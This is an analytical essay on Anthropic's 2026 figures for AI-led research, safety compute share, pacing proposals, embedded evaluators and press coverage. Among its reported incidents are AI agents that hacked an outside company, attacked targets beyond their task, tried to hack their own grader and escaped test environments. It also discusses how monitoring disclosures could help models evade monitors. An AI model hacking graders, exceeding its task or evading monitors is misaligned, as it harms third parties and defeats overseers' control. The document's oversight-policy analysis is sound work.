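Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. According to IT之家, the company did not count work as safety research if it also improved capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and more useful. Anthropic also left out the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are models that check for dangerous uses of Claude.

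Leaving out classifiers could make a large difference to a lab's reported safety share. In August, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute on R&D, including 6 for safety research, and another 20 to monitor that work. Its safety share is 6% if it leaves out the monitoring and about 22% (26 out of 120) if it includes it. This isn't an estimate for Anthropic, because its classifiers and OpenAI's monitors do different jobs, but two labs with identical safety programmes could publish figures this far apart if only one counted its monitoring.

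胡's examples of safety work don't include security work, such as protecting a model's files from thieves, and IT之家 doesn't mention it as an exclusion. Anthropic therefore probably doesn't count it as safety research or as one of the reasons the estimate is conservative. The choice may matter little, because most security work needs skilled people more than chips. It would matter more if a lab had thousands of agents searching its own software for flaws.

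### How the share can fall while the work stays the same

Suppose a lab uses 1,100 units of compute a week for research and classifiers. The table below shows what happens if the classifiers become twice as efficient or if the lab's total compute doubles, assuming all the newly available compute goes to capabilities research.

| | Capabilities research | Safety research | Classifiers | Safety share with classifiers | Safety share without classifiers |
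|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 940 | 60 | 100 | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Classifier needs half as much compute | 990 | 60 | 50 | 10.0% | 5.7% |
| Total compute doubles instead | 2,040 | 60 | 100 | 7.3% | 2.9% |

The more efficient classifier checks the same conversations just as well, and the safety researchers run the same experiments. But the safety share that includes classifiers falls by almost a third, and the narrower share that excludes them falls slightly, because the lab spends the savings on capabilities research. A lab that wanted to protect its safety share would therefore have a perverse incentive to keep an inefficient classifier.

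When total compute doubles, both shares fall by about half. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At fourfold growth a year, spending doubles every six months. Safety researchers would have to double their use just as often to keep their share at 6%.

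The falling share in the last row is still useful to anyone who thinks safety research should keep pace with capabilities research. Capabilities research has more than doubled, while the amount of safety research has stayed the same. But a reader who saw only the percentage might think the lab had cut its safety research in half.

Publishing the amount of compute as well as the share would prevent this mistake. If half of Anthropic's third-quarter spending went to AI R&D, 6% of that half would be about $23 million a week, enough to pay for more than 1,200 projects like the Claude agents' $18,000 safety project in April. A small share of a frontier lab's compute can support a lot of safety research if the lab has enough people and agents to do it.

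### What one week can establish

The July figures show that safety work received a small share of Anthropic's R&D compute that week, by the company's own classification. They can't show whether that share is rising or falling, or whether the week was typical.

Safety's share of a lab's R&D computing power could swing widely from week to week even if the safety team always used the same amount. If the team uses 60 units and the rest of R&D uses 540, the share is 10%. When a large training run raises the rest to 1,440 units, the share drops to 4%.

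A lab could also choose a flattering week after seeing the data. Anthropic published its figures about two months after the week they describe. Nothing suggests that it picked the week to look good, but an outsider can't rule that out from a single result. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a breakdown every two weeks that covers the whole period, so that a lab can't choose which weeks to report.

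The share also doesn't show whether safety researchers have enough compute. They might have used 6% because they needed no more, or because managers turned down their requests. A lab could report how much compute its safety teams asked for alongside how much they got.

### Checking the figure

An outsider would first need to know exactly what Anthropic counted as safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose that such definitions should let reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

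Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, the log for each R&D job would show who owned it, when it ran, which chips, code and data it used, and which agent, if any, started it. The lab would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, then use both AI and people to classify the jobs. An auditor with access to the records could then reclassify a random sample of jobs.

The auditor should choose jobs in proportion to the compute they used. Otherwise, thousands of tiny jobs would dominate the sample, and it could miss the few large ones that largely determine the result. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen this way from those labelled as having little effect on capabilities. If an auditor checked 30 of Anthropic's safety projects and agreed with every label, it could be fairly confident that less than 10% of the compute labelled as safety belonged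 elsewhere. That would reduce the 6% figure to no lower than 5.4%. If the auditor rejected six of the 30 labels, the best estimate would be 4.8%.

This check finds only work that the lab wrongly counted as safety. To find safety work that the lab had missed, the auditor would also have to sample the other 94% of R&D compute.

A lab may not want to publish descriptions of its projects. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's October assessment, but METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. An evaluator working under similar terms might be able to publish the corrected percentage without describing any of the jobs.

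Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand a determined effort to cheat. They argue that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%. That might be accurate enough to check a large cut in capabilities research, which the method was designed to do. But if the error is 6% of a lab's total compute, it could be as large as the entire share that goes to safety.

### Flattering the figure by relabelling

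The easiest way to raise safety's share of R&D computing power is to relabel mixed work. Suppose a lab uses 1,000 units of computing power on R&D, with 60 for safety research and 100 for projects that improve both safety and capabilities. If it starts counting the mixed projects as safety, the share rises from 6% to 16% without any change in the work.

A lab could also raise its safety share by shrinking the R&D total. If it reclassified 300 units of capabilities research as product development and no longer counted them as R&D, the safety share would rise from 6% to 8.6%. Moving the same work onto another company's chips would have the same effect if the lab reported only the compute on its own chips. Dean and Larsen list misclassified work and external compute among their biggest concerns, partly because both can happen without any intent to deceive.

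Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because when the aim is to limit progress, mislabeling safety work as capabilities work does less harm than the reverse. Anthropic applies much the same principle to mixed work. This prevents the first trick if the company applies it strictly, but someone still has to decide what counts as mixed. For example, testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack is safety work, but developers may also learn from the results how to make the model better at programming.

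The temptation to relabel would be greater if the share became a target. The economist Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that some proposals for slowing AI development would set a minimum share for safety research.

In Gan's model, the effect of extra safety compute also depends on where it comes from. If a lab doubles its safety research from 60 to 120 units by taking compute from capabilities research, the safety share of R&D rises from 6% to 12%. If it takes the compute from customers instead, R&D as a whole grows and the share rises to 11.3%. Only the first choice delays new capabilities in the model, but the safety shares are so similar that a reader would also need the customers' share of compute to tell which one the lab made.

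### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a much larger share of computing power than Anthropic has reported. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI gave a new team, Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, four years to solve the problem.

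OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept its promise. They said OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team never came close to using 20%. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%.

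The pledge was also unclear. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. OpenAI later said it had committed the compute to AI safety and denied having promised it to Superalignment. If so, the team's share of compute couldn't show whether OpenAI had kept the pledge.

Even on the generous reading, OpenAI promised less than it seemed to, because "secured to date" limited the pledge to 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. You's estimate for the growth in OpenAI's compute spending is about threefold a year. If its compute had grown at that rate, the pledged amount would have been under 7% of the total a year later and about 2% after two years.

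Anthropic's 6% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%, because Anthropic measured a share of a single week's R&D compute, while OpenAI promised a share of all the compute it had secured by a certain date. OpenAI published no regular updates on its pledge, and the public learned of the shortfall only when people who knew the team spoke to reporters. With regular figures like Anthropic's, the public could have learned of it within months, provided OpenAI had first explained what the 20% was a share of.

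## Why publish these figures, and who can check them

Anthropic published its figures because it thinks that governments and the public may soon have to decide whether to slow AI development, and that they can't decide well without information that only the labs have. This purpose is broader than letting outsiders check a promise about chips.

### The argument for publishing

Anthropic argues that AI has begun to automate its own development and that society may want to slow that development down. In Anthropic's view, whether to do so depends partly on how far the automation has gone, which only people inside the labs can see. It concludes that the labs should publish enough to narrow the gap between what they know and what everyone else knows.

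The third step is the strongest, because public tests of a finished model don't show how much of the work agents did.

The last step needs more support. If officials will decide, a lab could inform them in confidence, as banks do with their regulators, and publish nothing. Publication makes more sense if the public should have a say, or if officials might ignore what the labs tell them. Even then, these three measurements may not be the right ones to publish.

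### How slowing down became a serious proposal

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a federal law on the most powerful models. Developers would have to test their models, publish a summary of the results and engage at least one independent evaluator. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The law would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI R&D.

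Anthropic wanted the law to address biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as automated AI R&D, because it could make the other three dangers worse. But the proposal was meant to stop dangerous models, not to slow progress in general.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI labs issued a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances, by agreement among labs or governments. The signers wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signers and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

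The signers turned to a government because a lab that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow down. By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, was arguing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

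A few days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

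Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
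3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Amodei expects the second to need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. (Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce.)

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, both responded favourably. This was unusual, because these chief executives rarely support one another in public and Musk is a bitter critic of Altman (Ough, 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*).

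Praising a plan is easy, however. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

### Would any value lead anyone to slow down?

A measurement helps with the decision to slow down only if some possible result would change that decision. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab is within a year of recursive self-improvement, and would order a slowdown if the chance rose above 40%. The lab then reports that AI leads 60% of its R&D. If labs that close to recursive self-improvement are three times as likely as others to report such a high figure, the official's estimate should rise to 43%:

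(0.20 × 3) / (0.20 × 3 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.43

If they are only 1.5 times as likely, the estimate rises to 27%, and the official does nothing. No lab has reached recursive self-improvement, so nobody knows which ratio is more accurate. The threshold effects and uncertain ratings in Anthropic's index make the lower ratio more plausible.

The September figures describe one point in time and come with no rule about what should happen at 40% or 60%. In October, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

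A limit of half of all AI R&D at AL4 would be simple, but a lab could exceed it before anyone outside knew. In the earlier example where Claude's ability rises at a steady rate, the share goes from 26% to more than 50% in less than three months. A limit like this would need monthly reports, published promptly.

A lab could keep its share of work at AL5 at 0% indefinitely by having someone click "approve". This is a drawback of setting the threshold at any work at AL5, which might otherwise seem a better choice because AL5 is the level at which people are no longer involved.

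Most concrete proposals for pacing set limits on the models instead. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, for example, defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed. Under Pachocki's proposal, which Kaplan describes, labs would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

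Anthropic's oversight measurement would fit the second part of that proposal better than its automation index would fit the first. Before training a more capable model, a lab might have to show, for instance, that its monitors catch 99% of known kinds of misbehaviour. That would require a detection rate, which the September figures did not include.

Under one of Amodei's November proposals, a lab that had trained a model would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help develop a more capable one. Checking this would require another kind of figure, because an evaluator would need to know which model each agent was running. An overall automation figure wouldn't reveal a violation, because it would count agents the same whether they were running an older model or the one still in its waiting period.

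Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the waiting period but would require the lab to release the new model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor. During that time, outsiders could test the model themselves instead of relying on the lab's figures.

### What a lab could do to its own figures

If a government capped the share of work that AI could lead, labs would have a reason to report a lower share. Suppose AI leads 40% of a lab's work and the cap is 30%. The lab could have its agents stop once during each pipeline repair and ask an engineer to choose between two fixes. If the judge counted this as close direction, the repairs would drop from AL4 to AL3, and the lab might meet the cap.

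The engineer might always choose the first option, but some would stop and think, so even this trick could do a little good. It would be worse if the lab met the cap by changing the judge's instructions or keeping poorer records of what its agents did.

Without a cap, a lab may prefer to report a high figure. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and a model that does a quarter of a frontier lab's work appeals to customers and investors. If labs overstated their automation now and understated it once a cap existed, the published trend could look flat while actual automation rose steeply.

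Outside evaluators could make both kinds of distortion harder by controlling the task basket and the judge's instructions, and by re-rating a few categories each month without telling the lab in advance which ones.

### What rivals could learn

The three percentages could affect how much work a competitor delegates to its agents, though it couldn't learn how to train a model from them. A lab whose agents led only 10% of the work might hand over more before its monitoring was ready if it learned that a rival's agents led 26%.

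Disclosure could also reduce the pressure to race. A lab that wrongly believed its rival was at 60% could be more careful once it saw the real, lower figure. Because the effect could go either way, it might be safer for one evaluator to collect figures from several labs and publish only the average. The public could then see how automation was progressing across the industry without any lab learning exactly how far behind it was.

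More detailed figures carry greater risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as commercially sensitive, which may be why the company published the share of its compute that goes to safety research but not the amount. A full account of what the monitors miss would also help anyone trying to get past them, possibly including future models, which learn from text on the web.

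### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic addresses this problem by letting outsiders see the sensitive evidence and publish their conclusions. In October 2026, it began giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. They have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

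Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Both get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

METR published an assessment of AI R&D at Anthropic in November, and Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore tell roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

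That assessment, though described as "embedded", also had limited access. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees, without unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Even so, the public has already learned something through outside access that it would not otherwise have known. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version stated this less confidently and described a speed-up of more than twofold as plausible. METR read the private version and concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning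 threshold for automated R&D. However, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Because METR works with both companies, it could in principle use the same task basket and judge for both, which would make their automation figures comparable for the first time.

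More companies are due to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

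### Are evaluators enough?

Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison with banking, where regulators place supervisors inside banks. The supervisors are there because the government requires it, and large fines give them influence that METR lacks. The comparison is also weak because METR can't order changes, as bank supervisors can, and because it can publish its findings, while supervisors usually keep theirs about a particular bank secret.

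Karpf also expects evaluators to want jobs at Anthropic, where entry-level salaries can be around $400,000. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

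Staffing is the least serious of these objections for checking the index. Six people could re-rate 200 categories in less than four weeks if each category took one person half a day. They couldn't do much to supervise more than 3,500 employees and 30,000 agents, but they could check whether 26% is roughly right without watching every agent.

The evidence on METR's independence is mixed. METR published its finding about the early-warning threshold even though it was unwelcome to Anthropic. But a friendly evaluator might be slower to suspect a problem, and that bias would be hard to see from outside. Gyges' point about authority has no good answer under a voluntary arrangement, because Anthropic could end the access whenever it liked.

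Cotra (an AI risk researcher) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could check. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point.

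The automation index is more standardised than most claims about AI risk, so Anthropic could follow Cotra's advice without disclosing much. It could publish the name, weight and level of each of the 378 categories, with a sentence on why the judge assigned that level, and leave out the few that would reveal a research secret. Outsiders could then see how much of the 26% was routine debugging and recalculate the total with different weights.

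### What state laws require

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI safety. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
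| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

None of these duties includes reporting how much AI R&D is done by AI, what share of agents' actions pass through a monitor, or how a lab divides its compute. California's SB 53 comes closest. It requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A lab could include its automation figures in that summary, but it doesn't have to, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

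Incident reports would cover some of what Anthropic's oversight measurement leaves out, because they concern things that went wrong. But a lab could automate most of its research without a reportable incident, and the public would not learn of it through these laws. The Illinois audits might eventually include such figures, but at the pace Anthropic reports, much could change before they begin in 2028.

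### Compelling disclosure

If publication is voluntary, a lab can choose which figures to publish and stop whenever they become embarrassing. The journalist Kelsey Piper has called for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would take both choices away from the company. A subpoena could cover the ratings and weights behind the index, as well as the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

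Government bodies have begun asking questions. In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters pressing OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. Such letters don't compel an answer. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, went further in October and demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

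Anthropic has responded to the demand for more disclosure by arguing that some of its information could help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should see it but the public should not. This is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but a much weaker one for withholding the weights in the index. It also doesn't rule out a subpoena, because a congressional committee can receive documents without publishing them.

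Anthropic largely agrees with critics who say voluntary disclosure is not enough. It acknowledged in its June proposal that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient", and Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier lab. In the meantime, Amodei argues, a leading company can start a "race to the top" by adopting a good practice that others feel pressure to copy. Labs do sometimes answer one disclosure with another, as when OpenAI published its pretraining loss and Kaplan decided to respond "in kind". But OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute was also a voluntary commitment by a leading company, and nobody outside could enforce it.

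A subpoena would suit records that already exist, such as the July task list. It would be a poor way to follow a trend, because Congress would have to keep asking and each lab could calculate its figures differently. To follow a trend, Congress would need to pass a law requiring every frontier lab to report on the same schedule and by the same method.

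## How the press and critics received the figures

Reuters, the Associated Press (AP) and the Washington Post covered Anthropic's figures on 17 September, the day the company published them. The articles were mostly more careful than their headlines, but they often left out how Anthropic had arrived at the 26%.

### Headlines about Claude's successor

The most dramatic headline, in The Washington Post, described Claude as "taking over the work of building its own successor". The article, *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work* (Waldvogel, 2026), explains that people supervise the work Claude leads and that Claude never operated fully autonomously.

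AP chose a milder phrase, "helping to build", in the story that ABC News and the radio station WGAU both ran as *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). On WGAU's page, the browser tab shows a different title, "Anthropic's Claude is building its own next version, company says". Dropping "helping" leaves out the people who choose what to build and approve the result.

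Pakistan's The News International kept the word "helping" in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude is helping build its own successor* (2026), but the article's first paragraph refers to "the recursive self-improving abilities of artificial intelligence" as if models already had them.

Anthropic's wording encouraged this reception. The company writes at the top of its page that AI systems are "increasingly being used to build the next version of themselves". It describes the first measurement as the extent to which AI is building its next version, "as opposed to being built by humans". This phrasing makes people and AI sound like alternatives, although most of the work in the index involves both.

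"Successor" is easier to misread than "next version", because Anthropic had used it in its June definition of recursive self-improvement. Readers who remembered that definition could take the Post's headline to mean that the process had begun. AP and the Post both reported that Anthropic hadn't said how close it thought recursive self-improvement was.

### What the articles explained

Engadget put quotation marks around "leads" in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), which at least warns readers that the word is Anthropic's term and may not mean what they expect. Reuters used quotation marks in its first sentence but not in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, and never defined the term (Soni, 2026). A Reuters reader could easily conclude that Claude was directing a quarter of the research.

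Chinese coverage included both the fullest and the least accurate of the early reports. IT之家 explained the levels and reported that a separate Claude model had assigned them, but it also compared them to the levels for self-driving cars, which is misleading at AL4. By contrast, 东方财富网's *Anthropic称：2026年迄今 公司Claude在AI研发领域占比26%* (2026) is a single sentence stating that Claude "accounts for" 26% of AI R&D so far in 2026.

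A month later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) covered the levels, the human supervision and Anthropic's use of its own models as evaluators.

| Article | Mentions supervision of "leads" work | Mentions that nothing was fully autonomous | Who rated the work, according to the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News (AP) | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
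| Soni (Reuters) | No | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Waldvogel (Washington Post) | Yes | Yes | "An internal review" |
| IT之家 | Yes | Yes | A separate Claude model |
| 东方财富网 | No | No | Not mentioned |
| EconoTimes, 16 October | Yes | Yes | Anthropic's own models |

The most important omission is the one in the last column. Someone who read only the AP or Reuters story would probably assume that employees had counted up the work, and would have no reason to ask whether a Claude model had judged Claude too generously or how it had distinguished "collaborates" from "leads".

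AP and the Post also reported Claude's share in February as zero, while Anthropic's figure was under 1%. Reuters gave 1% in March, which could also be correct. The rounding matters little, but "zero" could suggest that Claude was contributing nothing in February, when it was already writing much of the company's code.

Reuters also wrote that AI "collaborated with humans" on more than 90% of the research work, in addition to leading 26%. The larger share includes the smaller one, since separate shares would add up to more than 100%.

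The Ukrainian article *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (Сизов, 2026) incorrectly reported that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring. The figures are for safety research and cover only R&D compute.

### Three misreadings

No part of the index measures what fraction of a finished model came from AI, but some of this coverage could easily lead readers to conclude that Claude built 26% of Claude. Сизов wrote that Claude "performs" over a quarter of the company's AI R&D, and 东方财富网 used the similar phrase "accounts for". The 26% also leaves out everything Claude does at AL3, so Claude's total contribution could be much larger.

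东方财富网 also reported a one-month figure as a year-to-date figure, which would be much lower. The invented series used earlier to show how the share could have climbed from 1% in February to 26% in August averages about 10% over the seven months.

The index rates work rather than jobs, so it is also a mistake to conclude that Claude replaced a quarter of Anthropic's researchers. The number of technical jobs at the company was growing over the same period.

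Anthropic's index measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how fast the work goes, so the figure does not mean that research became 26% faster. In November, METR separately estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Chan and Huamani, writing for AP, summarised the estimate as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year before. Their article then gives METR's narrower finding, which was about improvement on well-specified tasks.

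### The case for alarm

The figures appeared shortly after other worrying news about AI. ABC News noted at the end of the AP story that an Anthropic researcher had resigned the week before with a warning about the threat to humanity. The day before Anthropic's announcement, according to Soni, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and promised to publish such reports regularly.

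People had reasonable grounds to find the 26% alarming, even if some of the headlines were exaggerated. "Taking over" describes a process, and work was moving quickly from people to Claude. Anthropic itself warned that models speeding up their own development could be harder for people "to understand or control". If this is a danger, it makes sense to worry while people still supervise the work, because they may be able to do much less once the share at AL5 is large.

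The figures give much weaker support to any particular date. EconoTimes examined the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's October account of an unnamed contact at Anthropic who expected AI to surpass human researchers at AI research within nine months. The contact cited information from inside the company but didn't describe a model or a test, and Patel didn't explain what would count as surpassing human researchers.

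EconoTimes argued that the index can't settle the question, because it records how Anthropic divides its work and doesn't compare Claude's ability with anyone else's. This is right, and the index could overstate or understate Claude's ability. Engineers might give Claude a job they would do better themselves because they have no time for it. They might also keep choosing the experiments long after Claude had become better at choosing them, because they enjoy it or don't trust Claude.

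A direct comparison would give people and Claude the same problem. Anthropic did this in its April safety project, where the agents far outperformed two researchers, but the problem was unusually easy to score. Comparing how they choose research directions would be slow, since it can take months to find out which choice was better.

### Horowitz's four conditions

Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks AI is still far from a cycle in which models keep building better models. On a podcast released on 16 October, which EconoTimes reported, Horowitz gave four conditions for such a cycle:

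1. Models need less compute.
2. Training gets faster.
3. Models become more capable.
4. The gains continue in later generations.

"Zero of those four have been met," Horowitz said, also pointing to heavier training demands and limited supplies of AI chips and electricity.

Taken literally, this is too strong. New Claude models are clearly more capable than old ones, which seems to meet the third condition. The first condition is ambiguous because reaching a given level of ability has become much cheaper, but labs tend to spend the savings on training better models.

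Horowitz may have meant that no model has yet built a successor with these properties by itself. That is true, but then all four conditions fail for the same reason, so counting them adds nothing and doesn't show how far away the first such successor is.

The first two conditions also aren't strictly necessary. If each model designed a better successor that took twice as much compute to train, the cycle could continue for as long as the lab could keep doubling its supply of chips. Horowitz's remark about chips and electricity is more persuasive than the "zero of four" line, because a shortage of either could slow the cycle even if AI did all the research.

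The fourth condition may matter most. If the first successor improved by 10 points on some scale and each later one improved by half as much as the one before, the total improvement would never exceed 20 points. If every successor improved by 10 points, the total would have no limit. Anthropic's index can't distinguish these cases because people still supervise everything it covers.

### Did Anthropic publish the figures to impress investors?

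Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it released the figures. By early November it planned to do so later that month, and Chan and Huamani reported that the sale could be the biggest initial public offering ever. A high figure for how much of the work Claude did could help sell both the shares and Claude itself.

Marketers had already used an earlier Anthropic report in this way. The State of AI, a website, objects to people who used that report to ask businesses whether they were three months or three years behind Anthropic. It argues that other companies shouldn't expect the same results, because Anthropic builds the model, runs it on its own infrastructure and employs the people who trained it. It suggests that a business ask instead how much of its engineering work it has specified clearly enough to hand off, advice that also applies to the 26% figure.

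The site also describes an older suspicion about Anthropic's motives. Anthropic had declined to commit to stopping development on its own, reasoning that this would do little except change which company was ahead, and "plenty of people" read that position as self-serving.

The best reply to the claim that Anthropic published the September figures only to impress investors is that they invite regulation, which investors generally dislike. Wheatley presented the measurements as part of Amodei's plan for a coordinated slowdown. In December, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss while discussing how such data could help set limits on labs, including Anthropic. If the company had only wanted to impress investors, it could have kept repeating that Claude writes more than 80% of its code, which is a bigger number and easier to understand.

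Some of Anthropic's choices also made the company look worse. For example, its strict definition of safety research lowered the reported safety share to 6%, a figure the company would probably have left out of an advertisement.

Regulation posed little threat to Anthropic in September. President Trump had criticised the proposed slowdown within a day, and his administration was encouraging AI companies to police themselves. Anthropic could expect any commercial benefit immediately, while a binding limit looked distant. A limit that applied to every lab might even help a company near the front by making it harder for rivals to overtake it.

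The critics have commercial interests too. Horowitz's firm invests in AI companies, and a slowdown could hurt some of them. But this is no more a reason to dismiss the four conditions than the share sale is a reason to dismiss the index.

A commercial motive matters most where Anthropic made judgements that outsiders couldn't check, the clearest example being where it drew the line between "collaborates" and "leads". It matters less for simple counts, such as the number of blocked actions. Selling shares also gives the company a reason to be careful, because investors can sue over misleading statements.

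Soni reported that Anthropic would publish the measures regularly. Continuing to publish them after the stock sale, especially if Claude's share stalled or the safety share fell, would be better evidence of Anthropic's motives than anything it published before the sale.

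## Other ways to measure the pace

OpenAI published figures on AI's role in its own research eleven days before Anthropic did. By early December, both companies had also released data on pretraining loss, and METR had updated its estimate of the length of tasks AI can complete. Each of these measures gives some indication of how fast AI is advancing, but one can rise steeply while another barely changes.

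### OpenAI's automated research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company announced that it had reached the goal and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

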